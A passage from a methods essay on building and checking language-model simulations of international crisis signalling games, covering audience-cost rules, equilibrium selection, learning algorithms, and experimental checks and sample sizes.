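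A rule fitted to survey results lets the penalty depend on what the leader did. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, threatening force and backing down lowered the president's approval by 22 points compared with staying out, while threatening force and using it raised approval by 2 points compared with staying out. To turn these figures into payoffs, the researcher has to decide how much a point of approval is worth to the leader. If it is worth 0.5, a low-resolve defender that has made a threat gets −11 by yielding and −10 + 1 = −9 by fighting, so it fights. If it is worth 0.4, the payoffs are −8.8 and −9.2, so it yields. The surveys don't measure this value, so the researcher would have to try a range of values and report where the result changes.

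The rule would also need to allow for excuses, which removed the penalty in the same experiment. The program could randomly set whether a genuine excuse is available, so that a leader can't invent one.

The third option is to let other agents decide the leader's fate. *PoliticalSim* is a useful model because it gives its political actors explicit payoffs. Legislators elected by a district give 70% of the weight to local interests and 30% to their party's position. A government department knows what a programme really costs, while the legislative committee sees only the department's own unverified figure. The researchers can also switch individual mechanisms on and off while holding the rest constant. In a crisis game, the audience could include:

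- Voters, who see only public statements and the outcome, and choose between the leader and an untested replacement.
- An opposition party, which knows the leader's type and publicly supports or opposes the threat before the challenger moves. Its payoff needs care. If it wants only to discredit the government, it will oppose everything and its statements will be worthless.
- Three senior colleagues of a dictator, who choose in secret whether to join a plot. The leader falls if at least two join, and anyone who plots alone suffers a heavy loss.

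The audience cost is now a result of the simulation. If holding office is worth 50 to the leader, and the audience is 30 percentage points more likely to remove a leader who retreats than one who fights, the audience cost is 0.3 × 50 = 15. The cost is zero if the audience is equally likely to remove the leader in either case.

| Audience | What it allows | Extra model calls per round | Main source of error |
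|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | An exact solution, and a clean test of lock-in | None | The penalty may not exist |
| Survey rule | Different penalties for vague threats, excuses and war | None | The value of approval to a leader is a guess |
| Opposition or senior colleagues | Informed dissent, plots and differences between regimes | A few | Their payoffs are assumptions, and the model may not follow them |
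| 100 voters | Voters with different views and information | 100 | Simulated voters may react differently from real ones |

Voters are probably the least reliable of these agents. An audience cost is a treatment effect, the difference that a threat makes to approval, and language models can imitate people's answers well while getting such differences wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate change messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions, but their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The gap between staying out and backing down in surveys is only 11 to 24 points, so an error of 9 could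 decide whether a leader is locked in.

Making simulated voters' answers more realistic may not make the estimated effects more accurate. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar people, the individual predictions improved, but the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. Their experiments concerned climate change and disinformation, and newer models may do better on foreign policy. Even so, plausible approval ratings aren't enough for a researcher to assume that simulated voters are reliable.

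Simulated voters may also vary less than their number suggests. When Jang and colleagues put the same opinion question to the same persona 50 times, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations of question and persona. Asking once for the whole distribution of opinion came about twice as close to real survey results as adding up the answers of 100 personas. For most purposes, asking the model once what share of voters would approve should be better and much cheaper than simulating 100 separate voters. Separate voters are worthwhile when they need to talk to each other or see different news.

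It seems best to start with the fixed penalty and replace it only after agents have responded to it sensibly. On the evidence so far, I would add an opposition party next. But its value depends on voters judging it, so a researcher should first give it a fixed payoff for supporting real threats and opposing bluffs.

### Rules that change the result

Several choices that look like technical details can change the outcome as much as the features under study.

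The order of moves can change the result. In the program, the defender decides whether to fight after it sees the attack. If both sides must instead choose at the same time, as in Payne's game, the empty threat that subgame perfection excluded from the base game can succeed. The game without signals then has an equilibrium with no war as well as the original one, with war in 40% of cases. If agents avoided war, the researcher wouldn't know whether they had communicated well or had settled on the equilibrium without war.

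One side or both can be uncertain about the other. Undeterrable challengers, like those in the earlier examples, change the chance of war only once signals have started to work, so it makes sense to add this second hidden type after the signals.

The researcher must also decide whether types stay fixed when the same agents play several rounds. If the program draws a new type each round, every round is a separate test of the same game. If the defender keeps its type, reputation matters. A low-resolve defender loses 10 by fighting instead of yielding in the first round, but if this makes the challenger think it is resolute, it can keep a prize worth 40 in each later round. It may therefore fight even without an audience cost, and its behaviour would look like lock-in.

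A government's type can also change within a round, for example when an election follows a signal. The program would then need a specified probability of change and a rule for whether the new government inherits the old one's liability.

Finally, war can either end the game or be another stage of bargaining. If it ends the game, each side has a fixed value for war, and the 6/7 threshold comes from these fixed values. If bargaining continues during the war, the sides can learn about each other's strength from battles and settle before either wins. This is more realistic, but the value of war then depends on everything that might happen afterwards. The base game's solutions no longer apply, so it would be better to add bargaining during war last.

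### Software to build on

The base game is small enough to write as a short program in ordinary Python. Existing software is useful for checking the rules and for building larger versions.

Gambit, a free library for building and solving games, has a tutorial on a card game close to the base game. *Gambit Documentation* (The Gambit Project, 2026) explains that one player sees whether a card is a king or a queen and then bets or folds, and the other must respond to a bet without seeing the card. In equilibrium, the first player always bets with a king and bluffs with a third of queens. The two cards correspond to the two types of defender, and the bet to a signal. To turn this into the crisis game, a programmer would change the odds and payoffs, let the challenger move after silence as well as after a signal, and add the defender's final choice to fight or yield. Gambit calculates equilibria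 and beliefs but doesn't manage conversations with language models. The Gambit Project released a test version in September 2026 that changes how programs refer to positions in a game, so it helps to record which version an experiment used.

OpenSpiel is better suited to playing the game many times. It supports chance moves, hidden information, payoffs that don't sum to zero, and both sequential and simultaneous moves, so the researcher could compare the two orders of play without changing software. Gemp and colleagues have already used it to find strategies for language-model agents that traded fruit, arranged meetings and debated.

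Concordia, a library from Google DeepMind, can handle free text and larger casts. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes how it builds each participant from reusable parts, such as a memory or a set of goals. A participant can be a person or an organisation, which would suit an opposition party or a junta. A "game master" runs the world, and the designer can write some of its rules in code and leave others to a language model. For a crisis game, the type draws, liabilities and scores should be in code. Snow Globe (*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, 2024) can also group agents into teams that must agree on a response, but it relies on a language model to judge what happens in each round.

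Payne's code is also public, and extending it would make the results easier to compare with the original tournament. But the programmer would have to change when signals arrive, how the game scores a concession and what each leader knows, and these largely determine the outcome. It would be easier to get the small game working first and then add Payne's scenarios and escalation ladder.

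## How would one check that an extended simulation works?

Before running the simulation, a researcher needs to know what good play looks like. The base game is small enough to solve exactly, but it can have more than one solution, so two groups of agents can behave quite differently and both play well.

### Solving a small signalling game

The mild public threat lowers a defender's payoff by 5 if the challenger attacks and the defender then yields. To find the equilibria with this threat, we suppose what each type of defender does, use Bayes' rule to work out the challenger's beliefs, find the challenger's best response, and check whether either type of defender would do better by switching.

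- If only the high-resolve type threatens, the challenger believes the threat and stays out, so the low-resolve type would start threatening too.
- If only the low-resolve type threatens, the challenger attacks after a threat and stays out after silence, so the low-resolve type would go silent.
- If both threaten, the challenger's belief stays at 40% and it attacks. The low-resolve type gets −5 and would do better by staying silent.
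- If both stay silent, the challenger attacks. Neither type gains by threatening if the challenger would attack after a threat as well, so this is an equilibrium, with war in 40% of cases.

In a second equilibrium, the semi-separating one from earlier, the low-resolve type bluffs one time in nine and the challenger attacks 8/9 of the defenders that threaten. War then occurs in about 36% of cases.

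Gambit automates this search for larger games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* used it to solve its bluffing game exactly, but does not claim that the solution is unique.

### Choosing among the solutions

The silent equilibrium depends on what the challenger would believe after a threat that nobody makes, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine that belief. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) describes the intuitive criterion in two steps. One first finds the types that could gain from the unexpected signal if the receiver responded as favourably as possible, then supposes that only those types send it. The equilibrium fails the criterion if one of them would gain even from the least favourable response that makes sense under that assumption.

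Suppose the defender can hold an exercise that costs 45. A low-resolve defender would end up with −5 even if the exercise kept the peace, so only the high-resolve type could gain. A challenger that sees the exercise should therefore stay out. The high-resolve type would then get 55 instead of 20, so the silent equilibrium fails. But both types could gain from the mild threat, so the silent equilibrium passes in that case. A stricter test, D1, compares the range of challenger responses under which each type would gain. The high-resolve type gains if there is any chance that the challenger stays out, and the low-resolve type gains only if that chance is above 1/9. Under D1, the challenger therefore attributes the threat to the high-resolve type, which leaves only the semi-separating equilibrium.

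The economist Joseph Stiglitz objected that the intuitive criterion changes the belief about an unexpected signal but not the belief about the usual one. Zeng illustrates this with workers who produce 1 or 2 and can buy education to prove their ability. The criterion always selects the equilibrium in which able workers buy education and are left with 1.5. If only 1% of workers were less able, everyone could skip education and earn 1.99.

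Zeng's alternative compares whole equilibria by which one the sender's types would prefer to play. Suppose that in the base game the chance of high resolve is 90% and the exercise is available. In one equilibrium, both types stay silent and keep the prize, which is worth 100 to the high-resolve type and 40 to the low-resolve type. In another, the high-resolve type holds the costly exercise and gets 55, and the low-resolve type loses the prize. The intuitive criterion allows both equilibria, while Zeng's alternative selects silence because both types prefer it. A researcher should therefore list every equilibrium before the experiment and say which refinement, if any, the predictions rely on.

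### What learning algorithms find

A program could also look for an equilibrium with first-order methods, which gradually shift each player's strategy in whatever direction currently raises that player's payoff. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, tested four such methods on games with two types, two signals and two responses. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and from 50 near an equilibrium. The table gives the share of random starts that reached an equilibrium.

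| Equilibria in the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating or one pooling | All | All | All | All |
| Two separating, or one of each kind | All | All | All | All |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One semi-separating | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(PPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method.)

The algorithms did well where the equilibrium was strict, meaning that each type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best response to every signal. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that an equilibrium that uses every signal is locally stable if and only if it is strict. In a semi-separating equilibrium, the players are indifferent between some of their actions, so they have no incentive to keep to the equilibrium mix. If low-resolve defenders bluff slightly too often, the challenger attacks more,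 the defenders respond by bluffing too rarely, and the challenger then attacks less. Three of the algorithms kept moving in this way until the run ended. The optimistic algorithm, which adds a look-ahead step, settled down. With four types, it took far longer but still reached the semi-separating equilibrium from 82% of random starts.

Most of these algorithms miss the kind of equilibrium that the mild threat has, so an exact solver is a safer source for a benchmark. Learning also doesn't settle the choice between equilibria, because in games with several, the starting point determined which one an algorithm reached. The test is cleaner if the exercise costs 45 rather than exactly 40, because at 40 the low-resolve type is indifferent about imitating it, whereas at 45 the separating equilibrium is strict.

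### What language-model agents do with messages

The largest recent experiment on messages has no hidden types. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play four two-choice games for ten rounds. Each game was described in six ways, from neutral to international relations. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent a free one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and description and increased it in five. All five used social or team descriptions.

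Much of the original switching was mechanical. Without messages, 91.5% of agents using the model Qwen changed their action every round, even in a game where one action was always better. When Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions, a real message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For another model, Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did. A crisis simulation therefore needs a placebo, in which some challengers read an unrelated sentence of the same length instead of the threat.

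The nearest test of costly signals between agents with private information seems to be the bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures*. An agent caught overstating its number loses 4 points, and an honest agent that is challenged gains 2, so the penalty for bluffing depends on being challenged, as an audience cost does. Language models with low numbers bluffed between 11% and 73% of the time, while the equilibrium rate was two-thirds. A fixed bluffing rate for each language model predicted new choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium models tested. The penalty never changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether a larger one would reduce bluffing. No published study seems to have varied how costly a signal is between language-model agents with private information.

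### Four checks

The base game gives a definite prediction for each check. In the third, high-resolve defenders always threaten.

| Check | What to compare | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Do types act differently? | High- and low-resolve defenders offered the exercise at 45 | All of the first pay, none of the second |
| Do stated beliefs follow Bayes' rule? | The challenger's stated belief and the calculated one | They match after every signal |
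| Do bluffs fall as audience costs rise? | Low-resolve defenders with audience costs of 5 and 15 | Bluffs fall from 11% to none |
| Does play respond to payoffs alone? | Audience costs of 9 and 11, in identical words | An attacked low-resolve defender switches from yielding to fighting |

The third check will go wrong if the researcher counts every threat by a low-resolve defender as a bluff. When the audience cost rises from 5 to 15, the share of these defenders that threaten should rise from 11% to 100%, because the larger cost commits them to fight. Bluffing would then appear to rise when it is predicted to fall. The program therefore has to record what the defender would do if attacked, but challengers should stop attacking at the higher cost, so there would be no responses to observe. The defender could instead state its response in advance, or the program could make some of the attacks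 itself. For audience costs between 0 and 10, the equilibrium bluffing rate doesn't change, so a gradual decline would look more like human caution than equilibrium play.

Kingston, Singh and Blair's *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) provides a useful template for checking beliefs. Three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters played five games with hidden information, including two kinds of simple poker. After each action, Kingston and colleagues asked the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden state, in a separate request that didn't mention the action. They compared this belief with the Bayesian answer, then checked whether the action was a best response to the stated belief.

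They measured the error in a stated belief as the amount of probability that would have to move to make it correct. With two types, this is the difference between the stated and correct probabilities, so a stated 57% against a correct 73% is an error of 0.16. The models' average errors were 0.25 to 0.29, larger than if they had never updated their beliefs. Their actions fitted their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with about 37% for random choices. In the base game the challenger has two options, so random choices would fit 50% of the time, and any result should be reported alongside that figure.

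Kingston and colleagues calculated the correct belief on the assumption that the opponent plays the equilibrium, which can penalise a good player. If low-resolve defenders bluff a quarter of the time, a challenger that says 73% after a mild threat is right, although the equilibrium belief is 86%. The program can count how often each type threatened, so it can calculate both beliefs. It would also help to tell some challengers the bluffing rate, to test their arithmetic, and have others estimate it, to test their judgement of the opponent.

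Larger models may do better, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that more capable models update more consistently. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) still found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update within a conversation, but concluded that models with suitable tools could already make complex updates. Giving some challengers a calculator would show whether a failure comes from arithmetic. Better beliefs may not be enough, though, because *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in inferring a hidden fact did not reliably lead to better predictions from it.

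### An agent with no office to lose

A president fears losing office whether or not a researcher assigns a number to that loss. A 15-point penalty for backing down affects a language-model agent only through its instructions to maximise the score. If the agent carries out its threats because its training text describes leaders doing so, it will carry them out whether the penalty is 0 or 15, and the simulation will seem to confirm audience-cost theory without having tested it.

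Changing the payoffs but not the wording separates these explanations. An attacked low-resolve defender gets −10 from fighting, so it should yield when the audience cost is 9 and fight when it is 11. Multiplying every payoff by ten should not change either choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) similarly found that scaling all the payoffs in a cooperation game had no qualitative effect on the models' choices, while raising only the benefit of cooperation made them cooperate more readily.

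Other results are less reassuring. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models in two games about dividing money. In one, the other player had to accept the model's offer. In the other, they could reject it and leave both with nothing. Only five of the ten models offered more when the other player could reject the offer. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of selfish agents played a game in which cooperating earns the most whatever the other does. Agents using GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time, but those using Mistral Large did so only 4% of the time, which suggests that the word "selfish" affected them more than the payoffs did.

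The researcher can test whether agents respond to the size of a penalty or to its label by varying both. Some defenders would read that retreating incurs a "fee", and others that it loses them public support, with each penalty set at either 0 or 15. The audience cost works as a cost if the defenders' choices depend on the size of the penalty, whereas choices that depend on the label would mean the agents are acting out a role.

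### Recitation, wording and broken answers

Models' training data includes the game theory that the simulation is supposed to test. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with only the payoffs, they chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. Adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories also raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points. Either result could come from calculation or from recognising a textbook problem.

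It helps to include cases where the textbook answer is wrong. For example, the researcher could keep the audience cost at 15 but make war worth −20 to the low-resolve defender. That defender should now yield, but an agent that has only learned that public threats tie leaders' hands would fight.

Wording can change how players behave even when the payoffs stay the same. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and about 65% under two plainer ones, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59% under all three. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimated that describing a game as sharing between friends raised cooperation by 31 percentage points over a business description, though it used reconstructed published rates rather than new games. In the nuclear benchmark discussed earlier, the low repeatability came only from reordering the options.

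A neutral version of the crisis game would call the players A and B, give them numbered options and a fee, and not mention war, threats or resolve. This avoids refusals to fight that come from a model's safety training. The researcher can then add the crisis story and see what changes. If the audience cost has an effect only with the story, that effect may not be strategic.

Technical faults can produce data that look like a theoretical result. In the bluffing study, a limit on response length caused some models to return empty answers, and the program silently replaced these with a claim of one, the lowest number, which could never count as a bluff. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves. The pooled bluffing rate then appeared to settle near 34%, which matched the study's mistaken first benchmark. A crisis simulation should keep every raw answer and count invalid ones separately. It should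 also run at more than one temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. When Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2, the number of test combinations in which a model never varied its action with its situation fell from 16 out of 46 to 5.

People don't play the equilibrium either. In the laboratory games described earlier, weak senders bluffed 62% of the time in a game where theory predicted 20%. Human senders also tend to reveal more in cheap-talk experiments than theory predicts, according to research cited by Lorè and colleagues. An agent that departs from equilibrium may therefore be playing poorly, or it may be playing much as a person would. Telling the two apart requires people to play the same game, in the same words and for real money. Polachek and colleagues made such a comparison and found that four models were consistently more generous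 than people and two were consistently less generous.

### How many games?

Two levels of resolve and two of capability give each side four types, so there are 16 pairings. If there are also three audience-cost levels and two signal menus, the design has 16 × 3 × 2 = 96 conditions. One menu would have only free statements and public threats, and the other would add the exercise. Running 30 games in each condition would take 2,880 games.

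Once capability varies, the audience costs need to be chosen so that each gives a clear prediction. With the numbers used earlier, an attacked low-resolve defender expects war to be worth between −7 and −10 if it is strong and between −13 and −16 if it is weak, as long as strong challengers attack at least as often as weak ones. Neither defender would then fight at an audience cost of 5, only the strong one would fight at 12, and both would fight at 20.

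Thirty games are too few to compare single conditions, but most comparisons can combine many of them.

| Comparison | Games in each group | Margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One condition with another | 30 | ±25 points |
| Strong and weak low-resolve defenders, at one audience cost | 240 | ±9 points |
| Low-resolve defenders, at two audience costs | 480 | ±6 points |
| The two signal menus | 1,440 | ±4 points |

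(These are 95% margins for rates near 50%, and they assume that the program records the defender's response in every game.)

If each pairing appears equally often, half the defenders have high resolve. The researcher can either state those odds in the rules, which would raise the base game's equilibrium bluffing rate from one in nine to one in six, or keep the stated 40% and weight the results to match.

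The margins cover only the random variation in one model's responses to one description. Thirty repeats of the same prompt don't show how results vary with wording, so it would be better to split the thirty among three wordings. The full design needs 11,520 requests per model, with four requests per game for the signal, belief, attack and response. Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle, since the bluffing study reported model fees of about $80 for 1,855 games of several rounds.

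A smaller design could hide only the defender's resolve and offer one public threat with an audience cost of 0, 5 or 15. Running 100 games for each combination of two types and three audience costs would take 600 games. That is enough to show whether types act differently, whether beliefs follow Bayes' rule and whether a large audience cost commits a low-resolve defender, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the difference between any two groups. The design is small enough to repeat with human players, but it can't compare sunk costs with tied hands or test the effects of hidden capability.

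The payoff check needs even less setup because the agent has no opponent. The researcher can tell a low-resolve defender that the challenger has attacked and ask whether it fights or yields, 100 times with an audience cost of 9 and 100 times with a cost of 11. If the answers don't change between the two, the agent isn't responding to the penalty, and there is little point in testing it against an opponent.
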